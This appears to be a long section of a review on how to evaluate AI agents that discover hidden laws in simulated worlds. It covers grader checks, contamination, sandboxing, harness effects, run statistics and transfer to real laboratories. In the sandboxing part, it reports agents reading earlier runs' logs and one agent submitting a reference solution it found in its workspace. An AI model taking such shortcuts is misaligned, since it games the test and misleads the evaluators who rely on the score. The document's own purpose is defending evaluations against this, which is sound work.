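The newest models for which there is direct evidence are Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, from the first half of 2026. Both still missed unfamiliar kinds of law and ignored warnings from the fitting tool. It was mainly Claude Opus 4.7 that ran experiments that couldn't separate hypotheses, and it was the only one of the two to lose runs mainly because it dismissed real effects as noise or stopped too soon. Not every strong model shares these last failures.

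The other findings come from older models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest model in the 2-4-6 study, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the newest in the study of traces. The finding that code tools can harm strong models comes from tests of GPT-5 and other 2025 models. None of the four studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so the 68% and the I:C ratios may not hold for current agents. The 2-4-6 test would be the easiest to repeat, since it takes only 80 short sessions and needs no physics simulator.

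## Protecting the score from shortcuts and measurement error

An agent may fail a world because the grading program crashed, or pass it because it found an old answer file. Either way, the score doesn't measure how well the agent experiments. Seven checks guard against this, made in order from building the world to reporting the results. Several of the documented cases come from stress tests by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder.

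### ARIA's five worlds and alloy task

Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, tested an agent called Albert in five worlds. Each world has about five rules that differ from Earth's and gives Albert three to six instruments. One part of Albert proposes hypotheses, another picks which to test, and a third runs the experiments. After up to 24 hours, Albert submits a theory, and language models count how many rules it got right.

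These are the results for the two newest models, taking the best of three runs in each world:

| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Causal inference | All but one rule | All rules |
| Chemistry | All five rules | Two rules |
| Ecology, physics and genetics | At most three of five in each | At most three of five in each |

The grading does not penalize false claims. An agent that states three true rules and two false ones gets the same score as one that states only the three true rules.

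In the alloy task, the agent mixes 40 ingredients to make the best material it can. Each experiment gives noisy readings of four properties, and the agent loses points for each experiment after the first 15. The final grade uses noise-free values, so a lucky reading doesn't raise it. Rowstron and Chadha ran the task 50 times for each model and set-up. Some set-ups let the agent write code or pass advice to later runs, but these extras brought surprisingly little automatic benefit.

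### 1. Put the true law through the grader

Before testing any agent, the evaluator should write out the hidden law as an agent would and submit it for scoring. If this submission fails, an agent that found the law would fail too.

This would probably have caught the head-on collision in DiscoverPhysics that made GPT-5.5 fail despite its correct inverse-square law. One of GPT-5.5's programs softened the force near the source but still failed because the amount of softening didn't match the simulator's.

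The check can also reveal faults in the final fit. In one run that Wiemann and colleagues published, Claude Opus 4.7 submitted the correct constant for the gravity world, 1/(2π), or about 0.159. The fitting program then used only four of the agent's 14 trajectories and changed the constant to 0.191, which is 20% too high. The run still passed, but the same change could cause a run closer to the pass mark to fail.

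Next, the evaluator should submit the true law with slightly wrong constants and check whether it passes. Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, ran an agent in a world where gravity weakens as 1/r^2.3. The agent found roughly the right exponent in four of five runs, but predicted the later orbit well enough to pass in only one run. Chauhan suggests that small errors may have built up over several orbits. If an agent gets the period of a circular orbit wrong by 1%, its predicted position after ten orbits is off by a tenth of a lap, which is more than half the orbit's radius. A shorter test would be fairer to an agent with the right law.

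A world can also contain a law that its builder didn't intend. In another of Chauhan's worlds, agents had to find a conserved quantity, and they repeatedly found an unintended, energy-like one that was conserved to the limit of numerical precision. Chauhan kept those runs in the totals but drew no conclusions from them about how agents handle unfamiliar laws.

### 2. Keep some worlds secret and make new ones

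DiscoverPhysics keeps half of its worlds private so that models can't learn them from training data. ARIA keeps the rules of all five of its worlds secret, but then outsiders can't check whether the worlds are fair.

A higher score on public worlds than on private ones suggests leakage only if the two sets are equally hard. An evaluator can check this by testing models trained before the public worlds appeared. If those models score ten points higher on the public set, a ten-point gap in a newer model is not evidence of leakage.

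Evaluators can also generate new worlds for each evaluation. Chauhan does this for the constants, trajectories and test cases, but calls the result "contamination-resistant, not contamination-proof". New starting positions don't help if a model has learned that the benchmark tends to use an exponent of 2.3, so the evaluator needs to vary the form of the law as well.

An agent with internet access may find the answers even if it never saw the worlds in training. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that agents can retrieve them from the live web during a test. Asking a model for the law without giving it any data, a check used for NewtonBench, can reveal that it already knows the answer. But *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) points out that signs of memorisation don't identify how the information got out. The safest course is to cut off internet access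 during runs.

### 3. Seal off every run

In ARIA's early runs, agents could see old logs and shared folders, and they sometimes tried to read earlier attempts. Rowstron and Chadha don't regard this as cheating, because old logs are useful evidence to an agent trying to solve a problem. They responded by running each attempt in a sandbox and restricting what the agent could remember.

Information left over from earlier runs distorts the results because one discovery can count many times. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of finding a law, and the evaluator runs it ten times. If the runs are separate, about three succeed on average. If every run can read the earlier logs and copy a correct answer, every run after the first success also succeeds, and the average rises to nearly eight, even though the agent's experiments are no better. A second model tested on the same machine would start with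 the first model's answers and might look better because it was tested second.

ARIA also tested memory deliberately. In 50 alloy runs, the agent could pass general advice, such as "validate noisy hits", to later runs, while a program removed exact settings. This is a legitimate experiment, but the runs are linked, so one piece of bad advice can affect every later run.

Agents must be kept from reaching the answers as well as the logs. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a programming test that left the reference solution and the hidden tests in the agent's workspace. The agent read both and submitted the reference solution. In *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), another test for software agents, the builders discarded the first run after an audit found that agents could reach the hidden answers. They then removed those files from the containers and repeated the run.

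In a hidden-law world, the files to protect are the simulator's code, the held-out cases and the rubric. The agent should have no way to open them, because telling it not to look isn't enough. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) argues that isolation must be "structural rather than instructional". The simplest arrangement is to run the simulator on a separate machine that receives requests and sends back only results.

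### 4. Fix the harness and report it

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same day in September 2026. The Standard harness keeps the model's visible notes but discards its private reasoning after each move, and it drops the oldest turns when the history gets too long. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the reasoning and summarises old turns.

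| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, but the gap is still 36 points at maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol got that score with the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with 62.7%.

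Both harnesses are defensible because the Standard one compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the Adapter measures what each can do with its provider's own features. OpenAI recommends the features it uses in its products, and those features also give its models higher scores, but ARC Prize's own measurements confirm that the effect is large.

A harness that loses information can make an agent look like a poor scientist. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol dwelt on each move and made little progress because the harness had discarded its earlier reasoning, so it had to work out the game again every turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old turns raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

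*When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested this loss more directly. A low-cost model saw a fact early in a task and needed it later, after the harness had dropped it. The model succeeded in all 200 attempts when it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 when it couldn't, about as many as expected from guessing.

In a hidden-law world, if the harness loses an experiment's result, the agent has to repeat the experiment to recover it. An evaluator who measures regret would count the repeat as a bad choice, even though the agent was only replacing the lost result. Giving the agent a permanent table of its results avoids this.

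The evaluator should finalize the harness on practice worlds and not change it afterward. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) found that improvements on the ARC-AGI-3 games used for development often failed to carry over to new games.

### 5. Separate broken runs from failed science

The fitting program in DiscoverPhysics stops after 180 seconds. In one run in the Hubble flow world, it reached this limit and kept Claude Opus 4.7's starting guesses for the constants. The run passed because those guesses were already right, but the same law could have failed with worse ones. A fit for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the Ether world also ran out of time, and that run failed, though it would probably have failed anyway because its law missed the drift.

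Other faults are harder to interpret. In a run by Claude Haiku 4.5, the program skipped the fit because it had no recorded trajectories. The agent may have run no valid experiments, or the log may have failed, and only the transcript could show which. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) warn in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that shortcuts can inflate pass rates and benchmark faults can lower them. Evaluators should therefore read transcripts from passes as well as failures.

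Unreadable answers and broken equipment should each have their own category. Of Chauhan's 23 attempted runs, 20 gave readable answers, two gave answers the program couldn't parse, and one broke down. Earlier versions of the program had rejected valid equations over details such as Unicode symbols, so Chauhan fixed these errors and reprocessed every transcript with the same version.

Timeouts can result from an agent's decisions as well as from faulty equipment. In the alloy task, the Gemini models often wrote optimisation programs too large for the sandbox. Rowstron and Chadha count this as poor judgement about computing limits, which is reasonable if the agent knows those limits.

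The evaluator also needs a rule for repeating runs, written before any results come in. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* repeats a run only when the equipment failed, and reports scores with and without the repeats. The choice of which run to count can change a result substantially. Lencevicius estimated how much of the gap between the ARC-AGI-3 harnesses came from keeping the model's reasoning. In one game, a run scored 71 before breaking down, and its replacement scored 18. The estimated share was 57% using the replacement and 35% using the earlier run.

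### 6. Report every run, not just the best

ARIA's scores for the five worlds use the best of three runs. If an agent succeeds with probability p each time, the chance that at least one of three runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)³.

| Success rate in one run | Best of three |
|---|---|
| 10% | 27% |
| 30% | 66% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 80% | 99% |

An agent that usually fails can look as if it usually succeeds. In the last two rows, the gap between a fairly good agent and a very good one also shrinks from 30 points to about 12.

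Scoring agents by their best run also favours erratic ones. Suppose agent A always finds three rules per run, while agent B is equally likely to find one or four. A is better on average, by 3 to 2.5, but B scores higher on the best of three runs, averaging 3.6 to A's 3.

For the alloy task, Rowstron and Chadha show the spread of all 50 runs. If an agent succeeds in 15 of 50 runs, its true success rate in that world is probably between 17% and 43%. With only three runs, an agent with a true rate of 30% has about a one in three chance of failing every time. Single runs can be very misleading. Lencevicius ran the same model twice in the same game with the same harness, and it scored 58 and 18.

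An evaluator who reports the best of several runs should put the average beside it.

### 7. Count worlds, not runs

Runs in the same world tend to succeed or fail together, so five runs in each of the 22 DiscoverPhysics worlds are not 110 independent tests. In an extreme example from Chauhan's results, all five runs in a world with unusual drag passed the prediction test, and all five in a world with an unusual spring failed. Five more runs in each would probably have added little information.

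Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of its DiscoverPhysics runs. If every world were equally hard for it, its chance of passing a world at least once in three attempts would be 60%. The actual figure was 43.1%, because its successes were concentrated in certain worlds.

The standard error of the pass rate has to allow for this:

standard error = √[(B + W / m) / n]

Here n is the number of worlds and m is the number of runs in each. B measures how much the agent's success rate varies between worlds, and W measures how much its results vary within a world. W is pass@2 minus pass@1, which for Claude Opus 4.7 is 0.368 − 0.264 = 0.104. If p is the overall pass rate, B is p(1 − p) − W, or about 0.090.

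The standard error is therefore 7.1 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 40%. Treating the 110 runs as independent would give an interval of 18% to 35%, which is too narrow. Wiemann and colleagues report an error of only 0.3 points, but that figure covers only the randomness of redrawing from the same five runs. GPT-5.5's pass rate of 21.7% is well inside the wider interval, though comparing the two models world by world would be more precise.

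The wider interval applies to how Claude Opus 4.7 would do in other worlds like these. For its performance in these 22 worlds, only W matters, and the margin is about 6 points either way.

Separate worlds are sometimes too closely related to count as independent. NewtonBench's 324 tasks all come from 12 textbook laws, so an agent that struggles with one law may fail all 27 tasks based on it. The evaluator should group related tasks when calculating the interval, as *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* does for programming tasks from the same code repository.

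An evaluator with money for another 110 runs of Claude Opus 4.7 should spend it on new worlds. Five runs in each of 44 worlds would reduce the standard error from 7.1 points to 5.0, while ten runs in each of the same 22 worlds would reduce it only to 6.8.

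## How far the scores carry over to real science

An evaluator who makes all seven checks can trust the score as a record of what the agent did in the simulation. To conclude that the agent would also choose good experiments in real research, the evaluator has to assume four more things:

1. Doing well in the world requires choosing experiments well.
2. The score measures that skill rather than the agent's other skills.
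3. An agent that chooses well in one setting will choose well in others.
4. Real research would go better if agents chose better experiments.

Good evidence supports the first assumption, but only in some worlds. Experiments chosen by calculation clearly beat random ones on Murphy's enzyme reactions, for example, but careful selection made little difference in noise-free NewtonBench.

The second assumption is usually wrong for a plain pass rate. *Unsatz* reports a check on 490 failed attempts in which the evaluators fitted the constants of the true law to the data from the agent's experiments. In 268 cases (55%) the fitted law passed the hidden tests, so the agent had enough data to fix the constants but had the wrong law. In the other 222, even the true law failed when fitted to the agent's data, which suggests that the experiments were inadequate. The figure of 268 probably overstates how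 often the experiments were adequate, because data that can fix the constants of a known law may not be enough to distinguish it from other laws.

The evaluators also fitted the failing agents' laws to data from GPT-6 Astra's experiments, in worlds that it had solved. Only 11 of 197 then passed, so better data rarely fixed a wrong law, although an agent that had seen that data might have proposed a different one.

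Regret and the gap between chosen and random experiments measure how well an agent chooses experiments more directly than a pass rate does, so they are better candidates for predicting its choices elsewhere. Whether they predict those choices depends on the last two assumptions, which have much less supporting evidence.

### What the worlds leave out

In nearly every hidden-law world, the builder has already chosen the question. *Autonomous Research Agents* makes a similar point about benchmarks that ask agents to rediscover published findings, which all need a documented target to score against. The question determines which experiments are useful, so if the score measures what an agent learns about a force law, the agent gets no credit for investigating a probe that unexpectedly changes colour, even if the colour change is the more important discovery.

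The builder of a simulated world also decides which kinds of experiment the agent can run. Gandhi and colleagues warn that BoxingGym uses pre-defined types of experiment, leaves out limits on resources and covers few fields. In its dugong environment, the agent can only pick an age and get back a length. It can't tag one animal and measure it every year, which would separate that animal's growth from differences between animals. Some of the best experiments in science were possible only with a new instrument, and scores in these worlds don't measure the ability to build one.

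Most worlds count every experiment equally, but real experiments take very different amounts of time and money. Suppose one experiment gives 0.9 bits of information and takes a month, and another gives 0.5 bits and takes a day. An agent that can run only one experiment should choose the first, but a laboratory with a month to spare should usually start with the second, because it will have time to run others afterwards. Some worlds are starting to account for these differences. *MaD Physics* charges more for precise readings, and in *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a simulated medical database with built-in biases, agents buy experiments under different budgets.

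Instruments in the simulated worlds are noisy but rarely faulty. Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge that DiscoverPhysics has a little random noise and no systematic instrument errors. Averaging 25 readings reduces 5% random noise to 1%, but it doesn't correct a meter that always reads 5% high. To find that error, a scientist has to test the meter on a known sample. An agent can do well in DiscoverPhysics without ever considering such a test.

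Real experiments also have variables that nobody has listed. Suppose a laboratory warms up during the day and a scientist tests concentrations from lowest to highest. If the reaction speeds up, either the concentration or the warmth could be responsible. Testing the concentrations in random order largely solves the problem. But if the evaluator's model leaves out temperature, an agent scored on expected information gain gets no credit for randomizing the order.

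An agent in a hidden-law world can assume that there is a compact law to find. In a real cell, the result of an experiment may depend on dozens of interacting factors. A scientist then has to decide whether to keep looking for a simple formula or to measure the few cases that matter in practice, a decision that agents in these worlds do not have to make.

Rowstron and Chadha similarly warn that their own tests are "virtual worlds, not real wet labs", and that in real work the instruments and the objective may change.

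### A world with a flawed simulator

The builder of a simulated world can include some of these difficulties. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) asks agents to measure the thermal properties of a plate by heating it. The agent gets the results of one experiment and designs up to four more. It also gets a simulator to fit to the data, but in some tasks the simulator leaves out real physics, such as a glued joint inside the plate or heat escaping through its sides. For each property, the agent reports a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value.

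Three of the nine models show the pattern on the tasks with missing physics, at their default settings:

| Model | Ranges that contained the truth | Runs that named the missing physics | Runs with a gentle-heating experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 89% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 66% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 35% | 8% |

The other six models scored between 20% and 56% in the first column.

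Gentle heating helps because the flawed simulator is more accurate when the plate stays near room temperature. In one practice task, the plate's conductivity was 0.70 at room temperature but rose as the plate got hotter. Claude Opus 5.5 only heated the plate hard and gave a range of 0.80 to 1.75. GPT-6 Astra also heated it gently and gave a range of 0.68 to 0.72.

This is good evidence that a simulated world can test a kind of experimental judgement that ordinary simulated worlds miss. A prediction test would also have missed it, because the current Claude models and GPT-6 Astra predicted a hidden measurement within their stated range in every run with missing physics, even when they were wrong about the plate's properties.

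A high score doesn't prove that an agent chose its experiments well. At its maximum reasoning setting, Claude Opus 5.5 gave ranges that contained the truth 93% of the time, although it heated gently in only 18% of runs. It succeeded mostly by working out which of its data to trust. The "real" plate is also a simulation, so the missing physics always comes from a short list that Weston and colleagues wrote, whereas a laboratory has no such list.

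### Why simulated worlds are still useful

The strongest argument for simulated worlds is that researchers can control them. Weston and colleagues chose a single domain so that they could compute each flaw, trace a failure to its cause and change that cause. They could also easily retest a surprising result. After finding that advice based on GPT-6 Astra's strategy improved the scores of three Claude models, they generated new tasks and found the same improvement.

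All their main runs and tests of advice, across eight models, cost about $1,065. In a study of real AI research, a single project had a budget of $3,000 for the language model alone.

Another advantage of simulated worlds is that the evaluator knows the true law. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) points out that outcome-based scores give the same credit for an answer the agent recalled as for one it derived. It proposes checking whether the answer changes when the evaluator withdraws the data or reverses what the data shows. This check is easy in a hidden-law world because the evaluator can change the law.

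Agents also make mistakes on real data similar to the failures in DiscoverPhysics and the 2-4-6 task. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) gives agents real datasets and a neutral scientific objective, with no particular finding to reproduce. Four coding agents built on the same model scored between 58.4 and 60.3 out of 100. They were competent at coding and documenting their work, but weak at using controls, checking robustness and running tests that could prove their claims wrong.

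This resemblance makes the worlds useful for finding problems to fix, but it is weaker support for using their scores to choose between models. Even if every model stops too early in both simulations and laboratories, the model that does best in simulations may not be the one that does best in laboratories.

### Do different worlds give the same ranking?

If experiment selection is a general skill, a model that is good at it in one world should be good at it in another. This is the easiest part of the argument to test, but the published results can hardly be used to test it because the benchmarks share so few models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro led NewtonBench, and GPT-4o had the lowest regret in BoxingGym, but DiscoverPhysics tested none of them. Yuh and colleagues ran several methods on four benchmarks, but used Claude Opus 5.5 for all of them, so their results compare methods, not models.

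Where studies tested the same models, the results are what general ability would predict. GPT-6 Astra beat Qwen3.8-27B by a wide margin both in the faulty production systems of *ACED* and in Weston and colleagues' heating tasks. It is a much stronger model and would probably beat Qwen3.8-27B on most tests.

Results within single benchmarks suggest that skill at designing experiments is at least partly specific to the kind of problem. In ARIA's worlds, GPT-5.5 was far ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash in chemistry but slightly behind it in causal inference. Weston and colleagues tested the effect of advising agents to find conditions where the simulator is accurate and rely on data from those. With this advice, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 could handle conductivity that changes with temperature, which requires heating gently. The advice didn't help them with the glued joint, which requires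 comparing temperatures at different depths. It applies to both problems, but following it takes a different idea in each.

*Unsatz* tests what agents carry from one world to another. Agents that had a correct law for one world solved a related world with the same mechanism in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without one. On a control world without that mechanism, the figures were 2 of 42 and 1 of 64. Knowing the mechanism therefore helped where it applied, but there is no sign that having a correct law made an agent a better experimenter in general.

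Benchmarks with similar names may not measure the same thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. On average, scores on benchmarks meant to measure the same capability agreed no better than scores on benchmarks meant to measure different ones. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites contradictory results from CORE-Bench Hard and ReplicationBench, which use similar methods to test whether agents can reproduce published research. Two tests of experiment selection could also give contradictory results.

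Training AI agents on a benchmark may break whatever link its scores had with real research. Wiemann and colleagues think that reinforcement learning could raise scores on DiscoverPhysics, because models often fail a world when given a single attempt but solve it at least once when given five. They warn that higher scores wouldn't show that the models had improved at scientific discovery more broadly.

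*Openhagen Worlds* (2026) divides 15 kinds of discovery world into 12 for training and three that the model never trains on. If training raises scores only on the first 12, what the model learned is specific to those kinds of world. A gain on the other three would be evidence of a more general skill, though only within simulations.

### Replayed experiments from real laboratories

Tests that replay recorded laboratory results, like the gene searches described earlier, are closer to real science because nobody wrote the law behind the data, and there may not be a simple one. But the agent can choose only experiments that somebody has already run.

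Researchers disagree about how much language models learn from results in these tests, but they agree more that the models' performance is uneven. In the seven chemistry and biology problems that Akke and colleagues studied, language models beat the best statistical method on materials for solar cells and on self-assembling peptides, but fell short on others. No model was consistently best, which is further evidence against a single general skill.

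Their study also found a failure that most hidden-law worlds can't detect. In one search for the best reaction conditions, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the best ligand, CgMe-PPh. An agent in a real laboratory still has all its biases about real chemicals, but builders of hidden-law worlds try to stop a model from using what it remembers, so they can't see which of its memories mislead it.

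Edwards and colleagues offer the most encouraging evidence that skill at choosing experiments can transfer to new problems. Their small neural network also chose genes well in types of screen it had not been trained on. When a language model chose the genes for the first three rounds, the combined system found 5.67 times as many hits as random choice. But the network is highly specialised, and all the problems were gene screens with the same kind of result.

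Nobody appears to have published a study that tests the same models on both hidden-law worlds and replayed experiments. The closest available comparison uses neighbouring versions of two models. Claude Opus 4.8 beat Kimi-K2.6 on the replayed gene screens, and Claude Opus 4.7 beat Kimi-K2.5 in DiscoverPhysics. Two pairs of models can't show a correlation, and Claude's greater general ability would explain both results.

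### What happened when agents tried open-ended research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables receives unfamiliar data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for the language model and computing credits for its experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

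Both papers were rejected. The one on personas scored 2 out of 6, and the one on data detection scored 1. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, including running hundreds of experiments, and their early hypotheses were similar to the researchers' own.

Several of the failures were about which experiments to run:

- The personas agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. It got some positive results from the first and stopped exploring after five hours.
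- The data-detection agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, using small tests with artificial changes to the data. It then argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist.
- Both agents finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent, although their own reviews kept telling them that the papers weren't good enough.

These failures support the assumption that better experiments would improve real research. But better experiments alone might not have saved either paper, because the agents also wrote unclearly, ignored instructions and responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of rethinking their approach.

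The failures in DiscoverPhysics only partly resemble those in these two projects. Wiemann and colleagues blame failures there mainly on too little experimentation, which was also a problem here, although their own counts are spread more evenly across causes. But GPT-5.5's failures there came mostly from not considering the right kind of law, whereas the agents here started with reasonable ideas and dropped them after weak tests. A pass rate in DiscoverPhysics may therefore depend partly on thinking of the right kind of law, which wasn't the main difficulty here.

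Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They repeated the data-detection project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness, and saw most of the same problems. One difference was that GPT-5.6 Sol spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Stronger models have appeared since, so the study doesn't show what the best current agents can do.

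Laboratory studies provide even less evidence about selection. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026), a robot mixed dyes to match a target colour spectrum, and a language model reached the target in fewer rounds than a standard statistical method. The experiment is real but simple, with a fixed goal and reliable instruments.

*La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a series of 160 chemistry experiments in which people spent 34.7 hours on reasoning. An agent needed about one hour for the reasoning and ran experiments twice as fast. This shows that the agent saved time, but not that its experiments were more informative.

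In other laboratory successes, people made the important choices. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that when researchers tested drug ideas from Google's Co-Scientist on leukaemia cells, expert scientists guided the work and decided which experiments to prioritise. The results are therefore evidence about the system's hypotheses but not about its ability to select experiments.

No published study appears to have tested whether scores in hidden-law worlds predict success in a laboratory. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) summarises the closest study, in which agents operated an atomic-force microscope. Models that answered questions about the field well were not reliably competent at using the instrument. Hidden-law worlds are much closer to laboratory work than written questions are, so they may predict laboratory success better.

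### What a decisive study would need

The obvious study would score a group of models in hidden-law worlds, have them do real research and see whether the rankings match. Suppose a researcher does this with ten models and finds a rank correlation of 0.6, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The usual approximate 95% interval is

tanh(0.693 ± 1.96 / √7)

where 0.693 is the value whose tanh is 0.6, and 7 is the number of models minus three. This gives a range from about −0.05 to 0.9. The scores might predict research success very well or not at all. With 30 models, the interval would run from about 0.3 to 0.8.

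Even a precise correlation could come entirely from general ability, because strong models tend to do better at everything. The researcher therefore needs a general capability score for each model, and has to calculate how much of the correlation remains after allowing for it:

remaining correlation = (r_WR − r_WG × r_RG) / √[(1 − r_WG²)(1 − r_RG²)]

Suppose general ability has a correlation of 0.75 with scores in the simulated worlds and 0.8 with research success. General ability alone would then account for a correlation of 0.6 (0.75 × 0.8) between the world scores and research success. If the observed correlation is also 0.6, the world scores add nothing to what a general ability score already predicts.

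If the correlation between general ability and the world scores is only 0.5, the correlation that remains after controlling for general ability is 0.38. That would be useful, but a researcher would need about 50 models for an 80% chance of detecting it. Many of the available models are close relatives, so 50 of them would provide less information than 50 unrelated models.

Measuring research success is also difficult. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compares 25,139 expert ratings of research ideas with ratings from three AI judges. The correlation between expert and AI ratings never rose above 0.35, so an AI judge is a poor substitute for experts. Experts are inconsistent too. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment at a leading machine-learning conference in which half of the variation in review scores was subjective. With grades that noisy, a true correlation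 of 0.6 would be measured as about 0.42 (0.6 × √0.5).

A better study would keep the model the same and change who chooses the experiments. The agent would work on a set of real laboratory questions, but an expert would choose the experiments for half of them. If the expert's choices raised the success rate from 30% to 50%, the agent's own choices must have been limiting its success. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 90 questions in each half.

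The same design can test whether skill learned in simulated worlds carries over to real science. The researcher would train a copy of a model to choose experiments in hidden-law worlds, check that its general capability score hasn't changed, and compare it with the original on real questions. One analyst would interpret the results of both models' experiments without knowing which model chose them, so that differences in analysis don't affect the comparison. Running the test on replayed data first would cost far less than a laboratory study, which would be hard to justify if the trained copy chose no better on that data.
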